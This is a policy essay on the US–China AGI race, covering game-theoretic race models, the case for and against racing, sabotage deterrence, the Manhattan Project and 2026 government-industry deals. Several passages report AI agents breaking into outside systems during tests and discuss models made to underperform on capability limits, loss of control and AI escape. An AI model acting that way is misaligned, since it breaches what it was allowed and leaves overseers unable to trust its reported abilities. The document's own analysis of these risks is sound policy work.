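*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

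A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a team can make up for almost any lack of skill by skipping precautions.

In one example, two teams have e = 1 and µ = 2. Their choices depend on what they know, and the model's solution is an equilibrium, in which neither team could do better by changing its own choice.

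Suppose neither team knows even its own capability. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by s × ε/2. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra ε risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The reduction is larger than the gain whenever s is below 1, so both teams choose complete safety and there is no disaster.

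If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/2. Weaker teams take more risk because they would probably lose otherwise, but the more capable team still wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is one in three.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the weaker team takes no precautions, since losing is as bad for it as a disaster. The leader can then set its safety level as high as its lead and still finish in front, so a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.1.

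| Capabilities | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 10% | 0% |
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 50% | 90% |
| Average over all pairs | 33% | 42% |

Knowing more about each other therefore makes an uneven race safer and a close one much more dangerous. With these values, the added danger in close races outweighs the added safety in uneven ones, so the average risk rises. Other values can reverse this. If e is 0.5 and µ is 1, the risk is 42 percent when capabilities are public and 56 percent when each team knows only its own.

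With five teams instead of two, at the original values of e and µ, the risk rises to 60 percent even if nobody knows anything, and to 67 percent in the other two cases. The United States has at least three leading developers competing with one another, so they would be under pressure to cut corners even if officials concluded that China was far behind.

### How much a small lead decides

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their version, a state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

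1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If d is 0.1, the leader wins 62 percent of the time when m is 5 and 99 percent of the time when m is 50.

Danger usually rises with decisiveness (m), because states are tempted to cut corners only if doing so is likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public capabilities made the race safer than private ones when m was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. When luck plays a large part, a leader with a close rival gains little from taking risks, and a state that learns it is far behind can stop trying to win.

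A government considering whether to publish an accurate estimate of the gap should therefore ask how decisive the race is (m). Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states see a race as decisive when they expect rapid progress and are confident they know how to achieve it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American government was putting speed first. AI developers today can predict fairly well what they will gain from more chips and data, which suggests a high m. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, m is lower than they think, and their confidence is making the race more dangerous than it needs to be.

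The model also covers races in which the loser runs dangerous tests of its own, as AI companies do. Each side then benefits less from its own caution, so both are less careful. A state that fears disasters also becomes less careful when it faces a rival that fears them less, so the estimate should cover the rival's caution as well as its capability. *Safety Not Guaranteed* uses a related model and finds that a laggard whose relations with the leader are only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it catches up. If that is right, news that a rival has caught up should worry a government more than news that the rival has narrowed the gap.

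Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. Sputnik publicly revealed a small gap, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons, and no race followed. In the missile race, Americans who believed they were far behind built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. These cases fit the model only loosely, since the main danger of building missiles was war, while the model is about accidents during development, and four cases picked as illustrations can't test a theory. The models' percentages don't describe any real race, so the models are best used to find out which facts a decision depends on.

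### The argument for racing

The best-known official proposal to race is the first of USCC's *Recommendations* for 2024, which asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch the power to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to pay for them. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, so that suppliers had to fill those orders before others.

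In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI warn that the United States would gain little from racing if Chinese spies could steal the result or saboteurs could disable the data centres. They therefore want any state project to have much stronger security, as well as reliable control of the AI itself. A country can also race without a state project. Babin (2026), a Republican congressman, presents AI as a race against China in the newspaper article *Trump sees the China threat*, but favours "smart policy, not government control".

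Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are critics of racing, but they set out the case for it more carefully than most supporters do. It has four premises:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
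4. A rival is racing to AGI or is likely to do so.

Supporters add that AGI would bring great benefits, such as cures for diseases, and that it is better to have them sooner. They also argue that slowing down would do little for safety, because researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them.

Supporters of racing see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. In a simple version, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so a government with these payoffs would not need to estimate China's intentions. Yet supporters put great weight on the claim that China is racing. They may doubt that racing would be worthwhile if China were not racing, or they may need the claim to persuade people who have that doubt.

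The premise that AGI is feasible soon is easier to accept in late 2026 than when the Commission made its proposal. The premise about a decisive advantage is harder to judge. The best Chinese models were three to seven months behind in mid-2026, so if that gap holds, an American developer would have only months to turn AGI into lasting dominance. That could be enough if AI were by then improving itself very fast, but not if the owner first had to build factories, weapons or an economy around it.

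### Was China racing?

The Commission offered little support for the premise about China, as Garrison Lovely objected in Obsolete at the time. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes its statement that the two countries were "neck and neck", but the Commission was describing emerging technologies in general and said that the leader depended on the technology. Lovely also points out that the Chinese government's 2030 target for its AI industry was not far from what a market research firm expected anyway, which suggests plans for ordinary industrial growth.

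Lovely also found technical mistakes in the Commission's report. The report calls OpenAI a model, and it defines AGI as AI that is "as good as or better than" humans and also beats the sharpest minds at every task. Congress could not have used that definition to tell when the project had succeeded. These mistakes make the Commission a less reliable judge of AI, but they do not show that it was wrong about China.

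The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied to Lovely in a comment that supports the criticism and goes further. Gwern cites Steve Hsu, a physicist who has long predicted that China would overtake the West in science. Hsu met investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024 and reported no interest there in an AI arms race. He found people quietly confident that China could copy whatever the Americans achieved and sell it more cheaply, and said nobody would spend a billion dollars on one training run without clear backing from the top. This is one traveller's impression from before DeepSeek's success, but it is more credible because Hsu's earlier views gave him reason to report the opposite.

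Gwern then asks what the United States would do after winning. Suppose it reached AGI a year before China and showed it to the world. China would then know that AGI was possible and would start racing seriously. During that year the United States could sabotage Chinese laboratories, threaten air strikes, sell China access or simply enjoy the economic growth. Gwern doubts that anyone has chosen among these. A government should be able to name at least one use of the lead that it would really carry out, because the benefit of racing depends on what the winner does next. A supporter of racing could answer that a year's lead is valuable even without a plan because it leaves more options open, but most of the danger of racing comes early, whether or not the winner later uses any of those options.

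In March 2026, one of the Commission's analysts described China in a way that fits poorly with the 2024 proposal. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) writes that China seeks leadership through wide use and constant improvement of AI rather than "a single breakthrough model". Among the 2025 models she compares, the largest American training run used about 33 times as much computing power as the largest Chinese one.

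Luong leaves open whether China prefers this course or has adapted to a shortage of chips. If it has adapted, it might race once it had more chips, and the fourth premise would hold in its weaker form, that China is likely to race later. But she also thinks China's advantage may come from data that AI collects in factories and robots, which American companies can't easily match. In that case, an American sprint to AGI could succeed and still leave China ahead in much of the economy.

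As of December 2026, the evidence on Chinese aims supports at most the milder version of the premise. Washington hasn't consistently behaved like a government in an all-out race either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites its decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The paper also warns that China may start racing if it comes to believe American talk of a race. A proposal like the Commission's could therefore help make its own premise true.

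### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that these premises count against racing because a state that races faces three dangers.

One danger of racing is war, because a decisive advantage would have to include the power to disarm a nuclear-armed enemy. If China believed an American project would soon bring such power, it would have a strong reason to attack the project before it finished, for example by striking data centres or chip factories. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for Washington to avoid this. China might not understand what superintelligence means, in which case it would not be racing either. The project might stay secret, but it would be too large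 to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, in which case the race would be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

If Chinese spies can steal the work, China keeps pace and the United States loses the advantage it raced for. Good security would prevent the theft, but it would make an attack China's best remaining option.

A second danger is losing control of the AI, which would be most dangerous with an AI that could defeat the world's armies. A decisive lead also requires very rapid progress, since rivals would otherwise catch up, and this leaves little time to develop and test safeguards.

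Winning the race is dangerous too, because whoever controlled the AI would have as much power over other Americans as over China. One company, one project leader or part of the security services might control it, and democracy would then depend on the goodwill of a few people.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the choice is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, so even a suspicious government should hold back.

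That low threshold depends on invented payoffs, above all on how bad it is to be left behind. A government that feared permanent Chinese domination might put that at −20 instead of 0, and would then need to be more than 72 percent sure that China was holding back. Supporters and critics of racing therefore disagree largely about payoffs. Supporters think a lone racer gains more than it would from mutual restraint, and Katzke and Futerman think it gains much less. The estimate of China's behaviour matters a great deal if Katzke and Futerman are right about that, and not at all otherwise.

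### Replies to the trap

Several steps in this argument are questionable. China may be uninterested in superintelligence today but become interested in three years. In that case, the United States would have a reason to build a lead now, while no one has a reason to attack, so a rival's current lack of interest doesn't necessarily remove the motive for racing. But this assumes that an early lead would last, and the short lags of 2026 suggest that it might not.

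Preventive war may also be unlikely. Rendall and colleagues share the worry about racing but give several reasons to doubt that it would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and strikes might fail to destroy a rival's programme. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over computers that seem to be doing no harm. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, which would remove both the decisive advantage and the reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues still do not rule war out. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a visible, very rapid improvement in a rival's AI could convince leaders of the threat even if they had ignored every earlier warning. Taiwan, which makes many of the world's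 advanced chips, is already a possible cause of conflict.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, offers the most direct defence of racing on safety grounds. In 2024 he argued that a country with a comfortable lead can "cash in" part of it by pausing at the critical moment to make its AI safe. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him, since its leader uses its lead to improve safety. But a country with a six-month lead has at most six months for extra safety work, and only if it has measured the lead correctly and is willing to stop. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead this way, because it has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be properly controlled.

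Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation has a practical weakness because it depends heavily on whether the two governments can prove their restraint to each other. Even in a trust dilemma, both sides race if neither can tell what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman believe that imperfect checks would be enough, because mutual restraint is worth so much more than a race.

Together, the replies weaken the claim that racing must defeat itself, but they do not restore the original case for racing. The more doubtful a decisive advantage is, the less a government can expect to gain from racing for it. A government can avoid the trap by settling for a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman do not oppose. It would then have no reason to accept large risks to arrive a few months earlier.

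### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed using the threat of attack to keep the rivalry stable. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each power would make clear that it would disable any rival project close to giving its owner dominance. It would start with covert cyberattacks and could go as far as physical attacks on data centres. This threat would deter both sides from seeking such dominance.

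The threat of sabotage works differently from mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls. Nuclear deterrence punishes an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the dangerous event and so depends on an estimate of how close the rival is. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance in any year of making a secret dash for superintelligence, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90 percent of the years with a dash and 10 percent of the years without one. Only 32 percent of alarms would be correct, and about two in three attacks based on these alarms would hit a project that was not a dash for superintelligence.

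Even a correct alarm may come too late or lead to an attack that fails. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a programme, and few leaders would want to carry out a threat to strike another nuclear power's data centres. Copies of a model can also survive the destruction of the data centre where it was trained. The threat works only if both sides leave their projects exposed, so the stronger security that the Harris brothers recommend would undermine it.

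Deterrence might still discourage the most open kind of race. A government that announced a project for military dominance, housed in a few enormous data centres, would give its rival a reason to attack and obvious targets. Sabotage is much less useful against a gradual advance by several companies, because no single month's progress clearly justifies a war.

### The German atomic bomb

The original Manhattan Project began as a response to a rival's supposed progress. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb, and noting that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. The Allies inferred that Germany had a bomb programme because they knew it had the ability.

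Germany studied nuclear weapons early in the war, but by 1942 its army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the outcome and had given up control of the research. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, then funded only modest work on reactors. Meanwhile, the American project was expanding enormously. Emery-Xu and colleagues put its cost at 0.4 percent of the American economy by 1944.

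The Allies sabotaged the German nuclear effort without knowing that it had stalled. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at the Vemork plant in Norway, which made heavy water for German reactor experiments. Later attacks on the plant and its shipments killed Norwegian civilians. Germany had already decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb before these attacks took place. The attacks made sense given what the Allies believed, and they added little risk because the Allies were already at war with Germany. A government that acted on an equally mistaken belief in peacetime might start a war.

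The Allies gave up this belief in stages. Around the beginning of 1944, British intelligence concluded that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb, but the Americans wanted firmer proof. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an American team of soldiers and scientists who followed the advancing armies, captured the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. From these papers, the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. In April 1945 the mission found the last German reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction.

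The Americans tested their first bomb in July 1945, eight months after the discovery in Strasbourg and more than two months after Germany surrendered. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, when he learned that there was no German bomb to fear, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed.

By that time the project had other purposes. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan, which was still fighting. Some officials already expected it to give them leverage over the Soviet Union. Money mattered too. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran Roosevelt's office of war mobilization, warned him that spending was approaching $2 billion and failure would bring relentless investigation. Because of secrecy, few people working on the bomb knew what Alsos had found, and the scientists who did know were close to solving a problem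 that had absorbed them for years.

The war with Japan may have been reason enough to continue, but it was a different reason and justified less risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, later said it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. His colleagues' calculations showed that the danger was remote, and the test went ahead. If real doubt had remained, the argument that Hitler might get the bomb first could no longer have justified taking the risk.

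Starting the Manhattan Project was sound on the evidence of the time, because a German bomb would have been so harmful that even a small chance of one justified a large effort. But the estimate of that chance changed during the project, and nobody in authority had to decide whether the danger still justified building the bomb. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

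German scientists had made the opposite mistake. Ten of them were prisoners in an English country house when they heard about Hiroshima, and Heisenberg at first refused to believe it, because he had assumed that Germany was ahead. Because they were confident, they had one less reason to hurry, and Hsu thought much the same was true of the Chinese in 2024.

A government that starts an AGI project because of an estimate of China's progress could write down at the outset which finding would remove the reason for the project, and set dates for deciding again whether to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separating the analysts from the builders. The Manhattan Project didn't do this, since General Leslie Groves both ran the project and oversaw the intelligence work on its German rival.

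## Bargaining between a government and its leading AI developers

The US government has no AGI project of its own, so a decision in Washington to speed up or slow down takes effect only if Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the companies just behind them act on it. The government can offer these companies protection and favourable laws or threaten them with strict ones, while the companies control the models. How much either side can ask for depends partly on how far ahead of China both think the United States is.

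### What each side wants

Developers mainly want to release models when they choose, because releases bring in the money that pays for chips. They also want one national set of rules. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a federal framework that OpenAI proposed on 2 June 2026, the day after a White House order on advanced AI. The framework includes "reverse federalism", in which federal law would adopt recent and pending state laws. Developers also want the government's help against spies and against distillation by Chinese companies.

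The government wants early access to the strongest models, to use them and to test them for dangers. In the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra said the official position in the summer of 2026 was that developers should give only trusted users access to frontier models with weaker safeguards, and that models for the general public need strong safeguards that the government itself tests. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the White House agreed on a voluntary framework with the large developers but did not publish it, which annoyed smaller developers.

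A Senate draft bill from September shows what a fuller bargain could look like. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would impose a duty of care on developers, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Developers would accept a possible federal veto in return for not having to follow fifty sets of state rules.

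A wide lead over China strengthens the government's case for long safety tests, since the country has time to wait. It also makes security more important, because a thief who copied the best model would wipe out the whole lead at once. A narrow lead helps a developer who says there is no time for tests, but it also gives the government a stronger reason to demand early access. If Chinese open-weight models will have the same dangerous ability in four months, hospitals and power companies have only four months to prepare, and keeping the American model off the market for six months would protect them only for the first four.

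Developers know more than the government about how good their unreleased models are, while the government has secret intelligence about China, some of which the CIA now shares with the companies. A developer that says it cannot risk a delay could prove part of its case by showing officials its internal test results, and officials should ask why if it refuses.

### What a three-month delay costs

Suppose the government asks all American developers to stop training stronger models for three months while it checks their safeguards. In mid-2026, estimates of the American lead in general ability ranged from three to seven months, so a pause then could have left a lead of four months or none at all.

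This assumes that Chinese developers keep their pace. If they advance at k times the normal American pace during a stop of d months, a lead of L months becomes L − k × d. The values of k below are invented:

| What Chinese developers do during the three months | k | A 7-month lead becomes | A 4-month lead becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their pace | 1 | 4 months | 1 month |
| Speed up because they see a chance to win | 1.5 | 2.5 months | A Chinese lead of half a month |
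| Slow down because they have less to copy | 0.6 | 5.2 months | 2.2 months |
| Stop as well | 0 | 7 months | 4 months |

Chinese developers are unlikely to suddenly speed up by 50 percent, since they are short of chips and already compete hard with one another. Some slowing is more plausible, though it would take a while because they could keep copying models already released. Anthropic's own claims also suggest slowing. If the American lead would be about 18 months without distillation, as Chhabra estimates, then Chinese progress depends heavily on new American models, and a month of American delay shortens the lead by less than a month. A company that blames distillation for China's speed can't consistently claim that every pause shortens the lead by the pause's full length.

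Delaying a release harms the country less than delaying training does. The developer can keep working on its next model, so its internal lead stays the same unless lost revenue forces it to buy fewer chips. Chinese companies also have to wait longer before they can distill the new model. The gap between American and Chinese released products narrows, and the developer loses three months of sales, but that is mostly a loss to the company. Anthropic chose such a delay in 2026, when it initially held back Mythos and set up Project Glasswing so that defenders could prepare.

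A leading American developer's nearest rival is usually another American company. Anthropic and OpenAI released nearly equal models in November 2026, so either would risk losing customers to the other within weeks if it waited alone. A delay that applied to both would remove that risk. If an executive objects to a delay because of China, officials can ask whether the company would accept it if every American competitor had to wait too. If it would, China was not the main obstacle to the delay.

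Developers have also stopped work without being ordered to. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down and paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Eleven days is about 6 percent of a six-month lead. OpenAI evidently thought it could tolerate a pause of that length, but officials can infer little from it about whether the company could tolerate a three-month pause.

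### Opposite estimates, same conclusion

If a wide lead means that delay does little harm, people who think the lead is wide should be more willing to accept rules. Some prominent opponents of regulation have instead cited estimates of a wide lead at some times and a narrow one at others.

In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek's success showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and it asked for relief from state AI laws. That June David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said Chinese models were three to six months behind and warned that regulating too tightly could let China take the market. In July 2026, while newspapers were reporting that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had cut the lead to weeks, Sacks cited a wide American lead as proof that light regulation works. In September Trump said "we're leading by a lot" and promised not to stifle the technology.

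Each argument makes some sense by itself, since a narrow leader can lose first place through a delay, and a country that is far ahead has presumably done something right. But the lead does not show that light regulation caused it, because the United States also had about seven times as much new computing power as China and restricted China's supply of chips. Federal rules were also light while estimates of the lead fell from three years to a few months, which should count as evidence against the policy if a wide lead counts as evidence for it.

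An official can ask what size of lead over China would change a speaker's mind, to find out whether the estimate of the lead matters to the speaker's position. Someone who believes that safety rules do no good at all should argue about the rules instead, since the lead is irrelevant to that view. Supporters of regulation should have to answer the same question, because they can argue for rules whatever the lead is. They can say that a wide lead leaves time for rules and that a narrow one makes rules urgent because dangerous abilities are about to spread.

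### How much time safety rules take

The blog Astral Codex Ten argues that the safety laws under discussion in 2025 cost too little to decide the AI race. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass deaths, and report dangerous results to the government. The blog estimates the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, at about $5 million and $15 million, and assumes a large company would spend $25 million on the same work. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to that cost.

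People at AI companies told the blogger Scott Alexander that the true figure was nearer 1 percent, mostly because of complexity, staff and delay. Alexander adds another 1 percent for the likely next demands, outside audits and checks on the location of chips. With the total at 2 percent, an American developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one 9.8 times as large. If computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, the difference equals about eight days of growth.

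Alexander is an advocate of AI safety, and the 1 percent estimate is an informal guess. It also leaves out rules that mainly cause delay. A compulsory 30-day review before training would delay it by 30 days even if the review cost nothing. Alexander concedes that many larger burdens could tip a close race. By the same formula, ten rules that each added 10 percent to the original cost of training would together set developers back about nine months, more than the measured lead. So the argument works for laws like SB 53 but would not cover a slow licensing system.

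Chip sales matter more than the safety rules. Alexander cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling China advanced chips could cut the American advantage in new computing power from between 10 and 30 times to about 2 times. By the formula above, going from 10 to 2 means a loss of 21 months, compared with eight days for the safety rules. He points out that Sacks opposed safety rules while working to loosen chip controls. Supporters of chip sales reply that the sales keep China from building its own industry. Alexander doubts this, since China would probably buy the American chips and keep developing its own. Anyone who rejects an eight-day loss because of China should explain to officials why a possible loss of 21 months is acceptable.

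Some rules might even protect the US lead. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased weights, and precautions against an AI escaping from a data centre can also keep spies out.

### The case for defending the lead

Chhabra and OpenAI's Sasha Baker use a middle estimate of the US lead, which makes it worth keeping but possible to lose. Chhabra thinks a lead of six to nine months in cyberattack skills matters a great deal to national security, and that without export controls China might already be ahead. Baker stresses that a company that distills a model often copies its abilities without its safeguards.

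Their estimate is close to the independent ones, although the top of Chhabra's range is higher than the results for general ability. Their requests deserve more scrutiny because neither measure would hurt Anthropic or OpenAI much. Tighter chip controls hurt Nvidia and Chinese developers, and a crackdown on distillation hurts only companies that copy others' models. A government that agreed with them could still ask for something in return. It could give up chip sales and share intelligence to protect the lead on condition that developers use some of that lead for safety, for example by letting official testers examine each new model for a month before release.

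### The accord of 29 September 2026

Washington had an opportunity to make demands that month. AI companies had disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems during tests, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. On 29 September Trump signed a one-page accord at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

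1. Controls on its models during training and use, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by the models themselves
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and the accord leaves open whether laws will later require the same steps. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the company leaders had drafted the principles.

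The government gained little from the accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Each company finds its own auditor, and the accord sets no penalty for breaking it. The first two layers also depend on executives listening to their staff. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report from the same day that OpenAI's leaders had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor and a board committee could catch such a failure, but only if the company gives them enough access. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated it as already a success.

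None of the four layers mentions China or limits how fast a company may develop AI, so keeping the accord would barely reduce the American lead. In his remarks, Trump described AI as a contest with a winner, a loser and no "second place", and he saw no reason to do more with Beijing "because we're leading". The Star reported this refusal under the headline *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

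A president who believed in such a lead could have asked for compulsory tests or even a short delay, but Trump asked for neither. He had other reasons to go easy on the companies, including the growth he expected from their investments. The vice president also made clear that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Earlier in September, Republican senators had blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate. A company concedes less in a voluntary deal when it doubts that refusing would result in a law, however large the country's lead is.

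### The Super Intelligence Force

Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The name uses the new official term for AI, which Trump had imposed by an order announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

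Xinhua, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that the defense secretary and the White House chief of staff also belong to the group, and that it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The report is therefore due around the end of January 2027. The group is to review how companies report data leaks, hacking and other incidents, and to recommend improvements to the government's emergency response. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that by mid-October the group was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

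Clayton gave the group two aims, to protect the public and to keep the American lead in AI, the second mainly because of China. These aims will sometimes conflict. For example, a rule that made developers stop and investigate every serious incident would protect the public but slow the companies down.

Clayton's appointment also means that the official who oversees the agencies judging China's progress now leads discussions of domestic technology policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). He can compare a company's warnings about China with secret evidence that Congress and the public rarely see. But an official in this position would have a reason to favor a narrow estimate of the gap if he wanted to go easy on developers, or a wide one if he wanted to be strict. Clayton could reduce the problem by having the agencies write down a range for the Chinese lag,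 with their method, before the group discusses any rule. Publishing an unclassified version would let outsiders check whether the recommendations follow from it.

### Limits agreed among developers

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise those limits over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing a limit. This proposal is more demanding than the accord. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

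They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct tokens of a test passage the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would be a minimum that developers would need permission to go below.

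Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and its developer rewards success. This can make the model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a far more dangerous system.

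This measure is also easier to game than a normal benchmark. A developer usually wants a high score, which its model can't get without some real skill. Under a limit, the developer wants its model to look weak, and any model can be made to predict badly. Kaplan's objections weaken the case for this particular measure more than the case for limits. A better measure would combine several tests of dangerous abilities, with outside testers looking for signs of deliberate underperformance.

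China matters to the proposal because a deal among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Suppose the American companies reach a limit with a five-month lead and need eight months to prove that their safeguards work. Chinese developers who kept up their pace would catch up in five months and be three months ahead when the American companies resumed. If the Chinese developers relied partly on copying, as in the earlier invented example, each month they would make 0.6 months of progress through their own research and copy enough to close another 8 percent of the remaining gap. They would then catch up in a little over six months. Either way, the American companies would come under pressure to abandon the limit before the eight months were up. A wider lead would give them more time to finish the work, and Chinese participation could remove the deadline.

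One advantage of perplexity for monitoring China is that anyone can calculate it for a model with published weights. American testers could therefore see a Chinese open-weight model approaching the limit without Beijing's help. Chinese testers could not do the same for Claude or GPT unless the companies gave them access to the models' probabilities.

There are commercial motives on both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly level, so under a common limit neither would have to fear the other pulling ahead, and the limit could hold back newer competitors who lacked the staff to prove that their safeguards worked. Brockman has also helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light AI regulation. That makes his support for limits more surprising, but he has not yet given anything up for them. A company would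 send a stronger signal if it stopped at a limit while a competitor was still below it. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break American antitrust law, so the companies would probably need the government's approval.

### Paid warnings about China

Some of the public pressure in these negotiations is paid for. In May 2026, *Wired* reported on an industry-funded campaign that promoted the threat from China. Chinese state media then used the story.

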